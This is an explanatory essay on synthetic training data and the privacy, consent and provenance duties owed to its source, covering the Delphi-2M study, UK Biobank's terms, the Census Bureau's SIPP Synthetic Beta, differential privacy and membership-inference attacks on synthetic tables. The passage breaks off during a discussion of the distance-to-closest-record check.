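# Synthetic training data and the privacy, consent and provenance obligations of its source

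## What synthetic training data is, and what is owed to its source

Synthetic data is data that a statistical or machine-learning model produces, rather than data collected by measuring, asking or recording. Its makers fit the model, called a generator, to real records, texts or images (the source data), then draw new examples from it that resemble the source without copying it line for line. The statistician Donald Rubin proposed the method in 1993 so that agencies could share survey files without exposing the people in them, as Turner, Stoel and de Wolf recount in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (2026). Developers now also use synthetic data to train other models, often because the real data is scarce, costly or confidential.

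One medical study contains the whole chain. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, began with the health records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort of about half a million British volunteers. Each record listed a person's diagnoses and the age at which each first appeared, along with sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. To these records the team fitted a generator called Delphi-2M, a modified version of the language model GPT-2 that predicts the next diagnosis and its timing where GPT-2 predicts the next piece of text. Anyone who samples from it again and again, starting at birth, gets the complete medical history of a person who never existed. The team sampled 400,000 such histories and trained a fresh copy of the model on nothing else. They then tested the copy on real participants whose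 records they had kept out of the training set. It reached an average AUC of 0.74, against about 0.76 for the original. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks someone who gets a disease above someone who does not, so 0.5 is guessing.)

So the second model gained most of what made the records useful for prediction, although it was trained on no real patient's record. UK Biobank had made promises to the people described in those records. It is much less obvious whether the promises also apply to the second model or to the people who train it.

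### Transformed, augmented and simulated data

Methods called "synthetic" depend on real people's data to very different degrees. In *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025) divide the field into three categories. They illustrate the division with a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past résumés, most of them from men, and that learned to rate women lower.

Transformed data is a collected dataset altered, for example by adding noise, in a way that keeps the statistical properties needed for a later use. Amazon might have disguised its résumés this way before asking outsiders to look for the bias. Transformed data depends wholly on the collected data and inherits every gap in it.

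Augmented data adds examples that the collected dataset lacks. Amazon could have generated more women's résumés from the few it held, but only by assuming that those few were typical of the women it should hire. Augmented data therefore depends on the collected data and on assumptions about the wider population, and either can be wrong.

Simulated data comes from background knowledge, such as the rules of Go or the principles of protein folding, and may not require any collected data. Sometimes it depends on collected data indirectly, when someone extracts a general pattern from a large dataset and simulates from that pattern.

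Delphi-2M's invented patients fit this scheme awkwardly. Cofone and colleagues class the output of generative models as augmented data, which would put the patients there. But the proposed use was to stand in for personal data, and replacing collected data is their mark of the transformed kind. The choice matters because they hold that augmented and simulated data "mostly avoid" re-identification, since each row describes a hypothetical person. (They do allow that a generator working from a handful of minority records may produce profiles too close to the originals.)

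By contrast, Turner and colleagues at Statistics Netherlands rate the disclosure risk of synthetic data as high, and that of data from deep-learning generators as very high. They call data synthetic only if the method that generated it used individual records, not if it used only summary statistics and expert knowledge. This seems the better dividing line for deciding what a maker owes the source, because a row that describes no real person can still contain values derived from real people's records. They also distinguish fully synthetic files, in which a model generates every value, from partially synthetic files, in which it replaces only selected and usually sensitive values. Delphi-2M's patients are fully synthetic.

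### What the holder of a source owes, and to whom

Confidentiality is the most familiar obligation. A data holder owes it to the people in the records. They shared information on the understanding that it would not be passed on, and exposure could harm them. UK Biobank tells its participants that it agreed to protect their confidentiality in return for their data, and it makes scientists sign a contract promising not to try to identify anyone.

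Consent is a separate matter because it protects a person's say over what their data helps to bring about, and someone can object to a use even if nobody learns anything about them. A volunteer who wanted to help cancer research might refuse to help an insurer set premiums. Purpose limitation, the general rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another, protects this too. On the UK Biobank consent form, participants permit long-term storage and use of their information "for health-related research purposes", and they may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes withdrawal as the participant's right to control how their data is used. Synthesis makes that right hard to exercise. Researchers can delete a withdrawn participant's record, but that record helped to shape all 400,000 synthetic histories,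 none of which is hers.

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it and on what terms. Licence terms are the conditions an owner or custodian sets for its use. For a photograph or an article, these obligations are usually owed to the author or rights holder, who may want credit, payment or a veto. For a biobank, they are owed to the custodian, which needs to know where the data has gone in order to keep its own promises. Later users have a claim too, because they cannot judge a dataset without knowing how it was made. Cofone and colleagues argue that provenance disclosures should include the assumptions built into a synthetic dataset.

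UK Biobank's terms address synthetic data directly. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers to share a trained model that gives aggregate or summary outputs. If the model could generate participant-level data, "actual or synthetic", UK Biobank treats sharing it as equivalent to sharing the records, and forbids it. As worded, this rule appears to cover Delphi-2M. It is less clear whether it covers the second model, which was trained only on invented histories, because the terms apply to models trained on UK Biobank participant-level data. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* tells researchers to generate synthetic data only from published summary statistics, or by simulation that needs no individual records. Anyone who posts such data publicly must label it as synthetic and explain how and why they made it.

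Terms like these bind only the parties who signed them. In its oversight report, UK Biobank (2026) described three cases in which it believes individuals exported participant-level data, which then appeared for sale on the Chinese resale site Xianyu. UK Biobank called this a serious breach of its agreement with the research institution concerned, but a buyer on Xianyu would not have signed that agreement. Privacy law may still protect real data like this when the contract does not apply, whereas a synthetic file may be protected only by the contract.

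The remaining obligations are commitments about values, meaning promises about the purposes that the data, or a system built from it, will serve. UK Biobank promises to supply information only to bona fide researchers doing health research "in the public good". It owes this to participants, many of whom presumably joined for that reason, and arguably to the public as well. Individual rows don't contain this kind of promise, so it is the easiest obligation to lose when synthetic data is generated from them. A synthetic patient record has no public-good condition attached unless someone writes one into a licence.

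### Laundering and discharge

Synthesis can end an obligation in two ways. It discharges the obligation when the reason for it no longer applies, and launders it when the reason still applies but the obligation no longer binds whoever holds the synthetic data.

A duty of confidentiality can be discharged before synthetic data is generated. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age and blood pressure of its patients and the correlation between the two, after checking that the figures reveal nothing about any individual. A lecturer then uses those figures to simulate a thousand patients for a statistics class. The lecturer owes the real patients no confidentiality over the simulated data, because it contains nothing confidential about them. Under a similar proposal at UCLH, a London hospital trust, staff could always release synthetic data generated independently of real records, but anything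 derived from real records would first have to go through disclosure control.

Suppose a company holds patient records under a consent limited to health research. It trains a generator on them and sells the synthetic records to an insurer, which uses them to train a pricing model. Suppose too that the generator works well enough that nobody can learn anything about any individual. The company has then met its duty of confidentiality, but it has laundered the limit to health research, which no longer binds anyone even though the patients' objection to helping the insurer is as strong as before. Confidentiality and limits on use should therefore be treated as separate obligations.

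*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports a related criticism by the researchers Whitney and Norman, who examine how companies can use synthetic data to avoid consent requirements and obscure where data came from. Cofone and colleagues add that the law can worsen the problem because most privacy statutes protect only data about identifiable people. A technique that lowers the risk of re-identification may therefore also remove people's legal protection.

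A reasonable objection to all this is that a synthetic dataset that reveals only general patterns should be treated like published statistics. Insurers already read medical journals, and hardly anyone thinks a biobank wrongs its volunteers when an actuary uses a published death rate. The best answer is probably that the two differ in degree. Reviewers could see what question a published table was meant to answer, whereas a synthetic dataset can be used to study questions that nobody reviewed, including ones the custodian would have turned down. UK Biobank's rule for trained models draws roughly the same distinction, allowing summaries but forbidding participant-level output. Still, the objection shows that not every use beyond the original purpose is laundering, and people will disagree about where to draw the line.

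### Three kinds of disclosure

Whether a duty of confidentiality has been discharged depends on what an outsider could still learn. Researchers distinguish three kinds of disclosure, which Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, define roughly as follows:

- Identity disclosure: someone correctly attaches a person's identity to a record.
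- Attribute disclosure: someone infers sensitive information about a known person from the dataset.
- Membership disclosure: someone determines that a person's record was in the data used to train the generator.

*Anonymize or synthesize?*, a study of heart-failure data, uses a cardiology ward to illustrate three privacy risks. An attacker might recognise a celebrity's record, use demographic details to work out how severe a patient's disease is, or learn only that a certain person is in the dataset, which still implies that the person has heart failure.

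Synthetic data protects best against identity disclosure, because its rows usually correspond to nobody. Attackers can still attempt the other two. Shmatko and colleagues found that their synthetic histories were no more similar to the training records than the histories of held-out participants were. This result is reassuring about copying but is weaker evidence about inference. The expert panel that Pilgram and colleagues convened advised against using similarity measures alone to report privacy.

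People who were never in the source are harder to protect. If a company's synthetic data preserves the link between browsing habits and sexual orientation, the company can use it to guess a stranger's orientation. Cofone and colleagues count this as a privacy harm that no category of synthetic data prevents. Pilgram's panel agreed that attribute disclosure is meaningful only for people in the dataset, and that protecting everyone else needs "a broader ethical framework". These positions are compatible, and together they mean that a dataset can pass every standard disclosure test and still expose people outside it.

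### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the main attempt to replace such tests with a proof. It applies to the procedure that produces a release, and an inspection of the released file cannot establish it. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as fitting a generator and drawing synthetic records. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

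Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, any output is almost as likely as it would have been without any one person's data. The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much the probability can change, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including a person can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The term δ allows a small additional difference, and setting it to zero gives "pure" differential privacy.

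The definition also limits how well membership inference can work. An attacker who must say whether a person was in the source can make two mistakes, a false alarm or a missed detection. *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) states the guarantee as a floor under the two error rates:

P(false alarm) + e^ε · P(missed detection) ≥ 1 − δ

The same holds with the two errors swapped. With δ at zero and even odds that the person was in the source, the best possible attacker still errs at least 47% of the time at ε = 0.1, barely better than guessing. That minimum falls to 27% at ε = 1 and to about one error in 22,000 at ε = 10. Real attackers may err far more often, but the proof no longer guarantees that they will. Pilgram's panel accordingly held that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to zero.

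Differential privacy is very useful for a chain like Delphi-2M's because no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee without going back to the source. If the synthetic patients are generated with differential privacy, every model trained only on them has the same guarantee. The guarantee does not cover facts about groups, which the method is designed to preserve, or establish whether the patients agreed to the use.

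### Three questions for any case

Telling discharge from laundering in a particular case comes down to three questions:

1. Does information about the source persist in the synthetic data, and in models trained on it?
2. Does the duty persist, in law or in the rules of an institution?
3. Can an outsider check either?

In the Delphi-2M study, the synthetic data clearly retains information about the cohort, since the second model, trained on that data, predicts disease nearly as well as the first. A similarity check cannot show how much the data retains about any single participant. Under UK Biobank's terms, the obligations to the source extend at least to the model that generates the synthetic data, and perhaps no further.

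Outside checks on synthetic data are generally weak. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, screened papers from three major machine-learning conferences and found that many which used synthetic data invoked privacy without verifying it. At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, only a small minority of such papers backed their privacy language with a formal guarantee or a simulated attack. UK Biobank does more checking than most custodians could. It scans public code repositories every day for participant data, starting with patterns such as participant ID numbers, but a file of synthetic patients need not contain any. Outsiders must then rely on the researcher's account of how they made the file. Anyone can check that account by rerunning the code if the researcher used only published summary statistics, but if they fitted a generator to participants' records,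 the check requires access to those records.

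## The SIPP Synthetic Beta: how a statistical agency releases synthetic records

Unlike most people who receive synthetic data, a statistical agency can compare the data with the original records because it holds both. The US Census Bureau has done this for nearly two decades with the SIPP Synthetic Beta, a file of synthetic records of people that its staff generate from linked survey, tax and benefit records.

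The Bureau works under an unusually explicit law, Section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code, which limits how it uses information as well as protecting confidentiality. As *A History of the U.S. Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board* (2020) sets out, the Bureau may not use what people tell it "for any purpose other than the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". It also may not publish anything that identifies a person or business, or let anyone but sworn staff see individual returns.

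### Invented respondents and altered ones

Rubin's 1993 proposal grew out of his work on multiple imputation, a method for filling in missing survey answers. A statistician fits a model to the answers people gave, draws a plausible value for each gap, and repeats the draw to make several completed files. The differences between the files show how uncertain the imputed values are. As Drechsler and Haensch (2024) recount in *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, Rubin suggested treating everyone the survey had not sampled as missing data too. An agency would draw a new random sample from its list of the population, impute a full set of answers for each person in it, and publish several such files.

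This approach, called full synthesis, protects people well because the files need not contain any real answers and most rows represent people who never took part in the survey. But the synthetic data will lack any relationship the model misses, and the model may have to capture relationships among hundreds of survey variables.

Roderick Little proposed a less demanding version, partial synthesis, in the same journal issue. The agency keeps the records of real participants and replaces only some of the values. The National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) describes three options. An agency can replace sensitive answers, so that a neighbour who finds the right row reads an invented income. It can replace identifying details such as sex, race and postcode, so that the neighbour cannot find the row. It can also replace both. The US Federal Reserve was the first to use partial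 synthesis, in 1997, when it began replacing dollar amounts that carried a high risk of disclosure in its Survey of Consumer Finances.

The law sometimes leaves an agency little choice but to release synthetic records. The statistician Jerome Reiter, in *Synthetic Data*, gives the example of the Longitudinal Business Database, which records the payroll and headcount of every US business with paid employees. Because the figures come from tax files, both tax law and Title 13 protect them, and even the fact that a business filed a return is confidential. Capping the largest values would have left many exact figures in the file. Swapping enough values between businesses to protect them would have destroyed the relationships that researchers wanted to study, and adding enough noise to disguise the biggest employers would have made the data much less useful. To comply with their duties, the Census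 Bureau and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would release a public version only if it was synthetic, and they decided together whether the synthetic version was good enough.

### Building the synthetic file

The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) interviews the same American households repeatedly about work, income and benefits. Census Bureau staff combined nine panels of respondents, the earliest from 1984 and the latest from 2008, and linked them to their earnings records and to their retirement and disability benefits from the Social Security Administration (SSA). The resulting file, which the Bureau calls the Gold Standard File, covers about 783,000 people. Publishing it would be risky because much of the survey is already public. Anyone who matched a row in the file to a public survey record could attach decades of earnings to that record.

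To replace the real values, the staff need a model of the joint distribution, meaning the way all the variables vary together. They build it one variable at a time, using the identity

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₚ) = f(x₁) · f(x₂ | x₁) · … · f(xₚ | x₁, …, xₚ₋₁)

where f(x₂ | x₁) is the distribution of the second variable given the first. Suppose the order is sex, education, earnings. The staff first draw a sex for each record. They fit a model to the real file that predicts education from sex, enter the synthetic sex, and draw an education level. They then fit a model of earnings to the real file, enter the synthetic sex and education, and draw the earnings. The real values shape every model, but each draw builds only on invented values.

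Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, describe this procedure for version 7.0, which the Bureau released in 2018. The staff ran it four times to make four files, known as implicates. A researcher analyses each file separately, averages the results, and includes the differences between them in the margin of error, much as with Rubin's imputed answers.

The product has moved from partial towards full synthesis. Benedetto, Stinson and Abowd (2013), in *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta*, called an early version partially synthetic. Version 6.0 kept only two real variables, each person's sex and the link to their first recorded spouse. *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta v7.0* describes version 7.0 as fully synthetic, and the staff modelled even its pattern of missing answers. Version 7.0 still differs from Rubin's design, because the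 staff imputed values for existing records rather than drawing a new sample of the population.

### Testing, approval and access

Before releasing version 6.0, the Bureau's staff attacked it. Benedetto and Stinson (2015), in *Disclosure Review Board Memo*, describe how they took records from the Gold Standard File and looked for the nearest synthetic record to each one. They measured nearness as

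d(a, b) = (a − b)′ [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)]⁻¹ (a − b)

Here a is a real record from file A, b is a synthetic record from file B, and the matrix in the middle gives less weight to differences that are common in the data. Calculating the covariance between the two files requires knowing which synthetic record came from which real one, so no outside intruder could do it. The staff deliberately gave themselves this advantage. They also split the files into segments of about 10,000 records and made sure that the correct match was always in the segment they searched.

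Even so, the nearest record was the true match only about 0.1% of the time for single people and 0.3% for married couples. The second-nearest record was correct almost as often, so an intruder would have had little reason to trust any particular match. The rate for single people was about ten times the rate expected from picking at random within a segment, which suggests that the synthetic data retained a little information about individual records.

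The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, which must approve such releases, had used two standards for earlier versions. The share of true matches should not be "excessively large", and no more than about half of an intruder's best matches should be correct. The second standard is lenient, since a file could pass even if nearly half of those matches were correct. Version 6.0 passed by a wide margin, but a less cautious agency could approve a much riskier file under the same rule.

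The IRS and SSA also had to approve the release, and each new file needed its own approval. The Board had cleared an earlier version 6.0 in 2014, but the staff then found processing errors, generated the data again, and had to repeat the tests and the request.

Access to the files has become easier. Under an older U.S. Census Bureau application form, researchers could take away the results of their analyses but could not download the files. Now anyone with an approved application can download them, according to the Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*. Applicants describe their project and list the variables they need, and staff consider only whether the file can support the analysis.

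The Bureau strongly urges these researchers not to publish results from the synthetic file alone. Instead, they can send in their programs for validation, in which staff run them on the confidential data. Because validated results come from real people's records, staff review the output for disclosure before releasing it, and they report what they release to the SSA and IRS. The U.S. Census Bureau (2018) also requires most counts and estimates to be rounded. Reiter points out that validation leaks some information about the confidential data, as does verification, a more limited service in which researchers learn only how close their synthetic result is to the real one.

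### Measuring what an intruder could learn

The linkage test covers only identity disclosure. Statisticians measure attribute disclosure in two main ways, and a table small enough to work through by hand can illustrate both.

Suppose an agency surveys ten people in a village. It records whether they are over 50, whether they work and whether they receive a disability benefit, then publishes ten synthetic records.

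| Group | Real people | Real claimants | Synthetic records | Synthetic claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, working | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Under 50, not working | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Over 50, working | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Over 50, not working | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ruth is the only person over 50 who does not work, and she receives the benefit. Her neighbour knows her age and that she has no job, and wants to find out whether she receives the benefit.

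Gillian Raab and colleagues, whose group develops the synthesis software synthpop, propose an attribution measure that counts the real people for whom the synthetic file gives a single, correct answer. The neighbour looks up each person's group in the synthetic file, and if everyone there has the same benefit status, he assumes the real person has it too. He would be right about all seven workers and about Ruth, so the score is eight out of ten. The synthetic records for the remaining group differ in benefit status, so he learns nothing definite about its two members.

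Someone who never saw the file and guessed that nobody claims the benefit would also be right about eight people. A more careful baseline is the best guess from everyone's real data except the target's. For each of the seven workers, none of the other workers in the same group receives the benefit, so this guess is right. Nobody else is in Ruth's group, and only one of the other nine villagers claims the benefit, so the best guess is that she does not, which is wrong. Of the eight correct attributions, only Ruth's depended on the target's own record, and a summary score would not show that.

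Reiter, Wang and Zhang take a different approach and calculate how confident an intruder should be. They imagine someone who has a prior belief about one person's unknown value and updates it with Bayes' rule after seeing the synthetic data:

P(y | Z, K) ∝ P(Z | y, K) · P(y | K)

Here y is the unknown value, Z is the released data and K is everything the intruder already knows. The left-hand side is the intruder's posterior, which is what they should believe about y after seeing Z. In the worst case, K includes every other person's real record and how the generator works.

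Suppose Ruth's neighbour knows all that. One of the other nine villagers claims the benefit, so he starts by putting the chance that Ruth does at one in nine, or 11%. Suppose also that the generator blurs each group by adding one imaginary claimant and one imaginary non-claimant before it calculates the benefit rate. The rate in Ruth's group is then 2/3 if she claims and 1/3 if she does not. The one synthetic record in her group is a claimant, which is twice as likely if Ruth claims. The neighbour's odds therefore rise from 1:8 to 2:8, or a 20% chance that she claims.

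But an agency that uses multiple imputation publishes several files. If it released four, and each had one claimant in Ruth's group, the odds would double four times, to 16:8, and the neighbour's belief would reach 67%. If the generator did no blurring, a single file would make him certain, because a claimant could appear in that group only if Ruth was one. Reiter uses a similar example to show that fully synthetic data can expose someone whose combination of characteristics is unique.

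The two measures give different results for Ruth when there is only one file. Under the attribution measure she is exposed, because the obvious guess is correct. Her posterior is only 20%, because an informed intruder knows that the blurring could easily have produced the record. An agency worried about careless readers might prefer the attribution measure, which is also much easier to calculate. The posterior better reflects what the data itself reveals, but only if the agency has described the intruder's knowledge realistically.

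In practice, agencies have relied on simpler checks. Reiter found no standard way to assess the risk of fully synthetic data. Calculating posteriors for a file with many variables was so demanding that no agency had done it for a real release. For the business database, the Bureau checked, among other things, whether large synthetic headcounts were too close to the real ones. Differential privacy would limit how far the odds about Ruth could move, but when Reiter wrote, no differentially private method could produce accurate data with strong protection for a survey this complex.

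### Why accuracy and protection pull apart

The blurring that protects Ruth also makes the data less accurate. On average, it would produce about 2.9 claimants among ten villagers instead of 2, mostly because it adds false claimants among workers. Removing the blurring would correct the rates but expose Ruth. This conflict is hard to avoid when a statistic depends on very few people, because an accurate figure then reveals a lot about each of them. It is much milder for a statistic such as the median income of a large state, which would hardly change if any one person left.

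Stanley and Totty, who work at the Bureau, measured the accuracy of version 7.0 by running the same analyses on the synthetic and confidential files. Most of the analyses concerned earnings. For descriptive figures such as averages and counts, the median error was 8%. For regression results, which estimate how one variable changes with others, it was 24%. Their later chapter, *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, reports that a single analysis of disability insurance caused much of this gap, and that without it the regression error falls to 12%.

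A researcher would draw the same conclusion from the synthetic data as from the real data for 59 of 94 regression estimates, about 63%. In 31 cases, a relationship that was statistically significant in the real data was not significant in the synthetic data. The synthetic data produced a false relationship only twice and reversed a real one twice. A researcher who relies on this file is therefore much more likely to miss a real relationship than to report a false one.

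Some errors are expected from privacy protection. Medians, for example, were more accurate than means because synthesis tends to hide the extreme values that pull a mean up or down. Other errors came from modelling choices. The staff modelled how much people earned each year but not how their earnings changed from year to year, so the synthetic data gave inaccurate results in studies that followed the same people over time. When researchers added outside data after synthesis, the synthetic results bore almost no relation to the confidential ones because the generator had never used that data.

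These modelling errors probably did little to protect privacy, so a better generator could improve accuracy without much extra risk. In Stanley and Totty's experience, data that is too accurate to be safe is not yet a practical problem for surveys with hundreds of variables. That seems right for the file as a whole, but it may not hold for someone like Ruth, because a file that is inaccurate in most other ways can still expose her record.

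### Synthetic microdata for the American Community Survey

Bureau researchers have since tested full synthesis on the American Community Survey (ACS), the country's main source of detailed local statistics between censuses. In *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, Freiman, Totty and Dajani used decision trees to sort records into small groups with similar characteristics, then drew each new value from the matching group. In their presentation, Freiman and colleagues describe the goal as helping researchers develop analyses for later validation, and note that the views are their own.

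They compared the prototype with the sample of ACS records that the Bureau already publishes, which it protects by removing detail and altering some values. For regression-type results available from both files, the synthetic data led to the same conclusion as the confidential data 90% of the time, and the published sample did so 94% of the time. Almost 300 of the roughly 1,700 regression-type results in their test could not be produced from the published sample because it lacked the necessary detail.

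To test confidentiality, the researchers simulated an intruder who had the unprotected survey records and matched them to outside files containing names. They then generated synthetic data twice, training the generator once with the households the intruder had correctly identified and once without them. In each of three states, most of these households had a similar synthetic record somewhere in the state, whether or not the generator had used their data. The share with a similar record differed between the two versions by at most 1.1 percentage points. Within smaller local areas, most of the households had no similar record, and the two versions differed by at most 2.5 points.

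This is a better test than counting lookalikes because it includes a baseline. If a household has a synthetic double even when the generator never saw its data, the double reveals very little about whether the household was in the survey. But the result is an average over many households, so a few people in Ruth's position could be badly exposed without moving it by a percentage point. Membership inference experiments look for such people by repeating the comparison for individual records. The ACS result also concerns similar records, so it does not show how well an intruder could infer one sensitive answer.

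### The 2026 order against noise infusion

On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, restricted how the Bureau may protect published statistics. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, makes coarsening the preferred method, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or by grouping ages into ranges. It allows suppression, or withholding figures, as a last resort. It bans noise infusion, which it defines as modifying a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries".

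The order does not mention synthetic data, and its definition fits synthetic data poorly. A generator that replaces every value in a file does not add noise to certain entries. Partial synthesis comes closer because it changes selected entries at random, but it replaces the original values rather than adding noise to them.

The Bureau has nevertheless interpreted the order's ban as covering some uses of synthetic data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), published in August, lists the use of synthetic data as a form of noise infusion. As Hart (2026) explains in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, DS025, the policy document for the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, still permits synthetic data for simulation, for filling in missing answers and for developing code that staff will later run on confidential data. It prohibits synthesis as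 the final protection for a published product, and gives partial synthesis of sensitive ACS answers as an example.

The SIPP Synthetic Beta appears to be safe from the order for now. Brookings' *What's the noise?* lists both the file and its validation service as exempt, and the order applies only to new products, whereas version 7.0 dates from 2018. The file's main use also fits what DS025 permits, because researchers develop their code on the synthetic data and get their final results from the confidential file. The ACS prototype has the same purpose. A new public release of either could still be harder to classify, since some users would probably treat the synthetic file as the finished product. Rubin meant agencies to publish imputed people for that use when he proposed the idea in 1993, but the Bureau can no longer do so.

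People disagree about whether the order will make statistics more accurate. Bureau leaders argue that noise changes published figures in ways that are difficult to explain, and users can at least see when a figure is missing or rounded. But a town can't use a figure that is missing. In *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) expect small and rural communities to lose the most, because their data is the hardest to protect by other means. On 4 August the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to new ACS data. It also has to replace existing uses of synthesis in that survey. Reiter describes one such use, which replaces identifying details in the riskiest records to protect people living in places such as prisons and shelters.

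The order does not weaken the Bureau's duty to protect the people in its surveys, though the department could change the methods the Bureau uses to do so. It states that the policy must not be read to conflict with any statute, so Title 13 remains in force. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said in August that its interpretation of Title 13 had not changed. Under that interpretation, the Bureau still cannot publish anything that would let someone re-identify a respondent, including by reconstructing the underlying records.

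The Bureau has treated that obligation as continuing throughout the SIPP Synthetic Beta. Its staff tested the synthetic records for disclosure risk, obtained approval from all three agencies, and still review every result from the confidential file. By contrast, a company might generate synthetic records and then treat its promises to the people behind them as finished.

The limit on use is less secure once the file leaves the Bureau. Title 13 restricts the Bureau to statistical purposes, but its staff do not judge an applicant's purpose when deciding who may download the synthetic data. Outsiders also cannot check much of the privacy protection themselves. A researcher can have a result validated, but cannot repeat the linkage test without the Gold Standard File. Stanley and Totty add that the Bureau withheld many details of the version 7.0 models to stop anyone from reconstructing the original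 records or linking the synthetic file to the public survey.

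## Attacks on synthetic tables that had passed privacy checks

Before the Census Bureau released its synthetic file, its staff tried to match the records to real people. Many companies and researchers who make synthetic tables run an easier check, which measures how close the synthetic records are to the real ones. A file can pass this check and still reveal whether a particular person was in the source data.

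### Distance to the closest record

The check's usual name is distance to the closest record, or DCR. For each synthetic record, the maker finds the most similar record in the source data and measures how far apart the two are, typically by adding up the differences in the numerical columns and the mismatches in the others. A small distance may mean only that many people are alike, so the maker also needs a baseline. They set aside some real records (the holdout), fit the generator without them, and measure how close they come to the source. The file passes if

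5th percentile of distance(synthetic, source) ≥ 5th percentile of distance(holdout, source)

To pass, the closest synthetic records must be no closer to the source records than other real people's records are. Makers often also count exact copies. Some divide each synthetic record's distance to the closest source record by its distance to the second-closest, to give unusual people more protection.

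The check is appealing because it is quick and works with any generator. *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* recommends a comparison with holdout records as practical and "assumption-free". The similarity check on Delphi-2M's synthetic patients was of the same general kind. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve companies that sell synthetic data. Almost all claimed to comply with privacy law. Five offered no differential privacy and relied on similarity checks alone.

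One weakness is that the 5th percentile describes the synthetic file as a whole, whereas the maker owes confidentiality to each person in the source data. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* gives an extreme example. The source has ten records, three of which lie far from the rest. The synthetic file contains those three, very slightly altered, along with 70 copies of a single point in the middle. The file passes because the three near-copies make up only 4% of it, so the 5th percentile falls among the harmless copies.

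The check can also fail a safe file. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that where real people's records are closely clustered, some synthetic records will resemble them whoever is in the source. The American Community Survey test avoided this problem by comparing data generated with and without the people at risk. A file can also depend heavily on someone without containing any record that resembles theirs.

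### Learning to recognise one person's influence

A membership inference attack looks for that dependence directly. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, used such an attack for what they describe as the first quantitative evaluation of how much privacy synthetic data adds. Their attacker has the target's full record, knows which method the data holder used to train the generator, and holds a reference sample of other people from the same population. The attacker then trains practice generators, known as shadow models:

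1. Draw several datasets from the reference sample and fit a generator to each.
2. Produce synthetic files from these generators and label them "out", because the target was in none of the datasets.
3. Add the target's record to each dataset, fit the generators again, and label the new files "in".
4. Reduce every file to a list of summary figures, such as column averages, category counts or correlations.
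5. Train a classifier to tell "in" files from "out" files, then apply it to the file that the data holder published.

Suppose the target is a patient with a very large hospital bill. If generators trained on data that includes that bill tend to produce files with higher average charges, the classifier can learn to use the difference, even if no synthetic patient resembles the target.

The team tried this on Texas hospital records and on Adult, a widely used extract of US census data, with 1,000 records in each source and each synthetic file. From each dataset they picked five people at random and five outliers, who had either a rare category or an extreme number. They scored the result as a privacy gain:

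gain = 1 − [P(attacker says "in" | in) − P(attacker says "in" | out)]

A gain of 1 means the synthetic file did not help the attacker, and a gain of 0 means it exposed the person's presence as fully as the real records would. If the target is equally likely to be in the real records or not, an attacker is right 60% of the time at a gain of 0.8.

The people picked at random had gains close to 1, but the outliers' gains were much lower. In the simplest version of the attack, four of the five Texas outliers had average gains below 0.8 with all three of the ordinary generators tested. One had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, a neural-network generator, so the attacker was almost never wrong about that person. A data holder could not easily have predicted who was at risk, because that changed with the generator and with the summary figures the attacker used. Even a generator that drew each column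 independently left some people exposed.

Stadler and her co-authors also tested two differentially private generators with ε at 0.1. The gain should then never fall below about 0.89, but two of the five Texas outliers had gains under 0.1. The team traced the problem to a step the proof did not cover, in which both programs read the list of categories and the range of each numerical column from the real data. A rare category or record-high bill could therefore show up in the output. When the team supplied this information separately, the gain for most outliers rose to the guaranteed level.

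Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, dispute much of this. They found that the "out" datasets used to test the attack contained no outliers, so the attacker only had to notice that some outlier was present. When they added other outliers to those datasets, the attack succeeded far less often. They also blame this flaw in the test, rather than the software, for the apparent failure of differential privacy. Their objection to the test is serious, but the flaw is harder to accept as the whole explanation for that failure, since repairing the software removed most of the leak.

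### Files that passed and leaked

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) compared the distance check with the attack in *The DCR Delusion*. They combined three generators with three datasets (Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and a sample of the UK census) and produced more than 10,000 synthetic files. In each combination, they targeted 100 people whose records looked unusual, training 1,000 shadow models for each.

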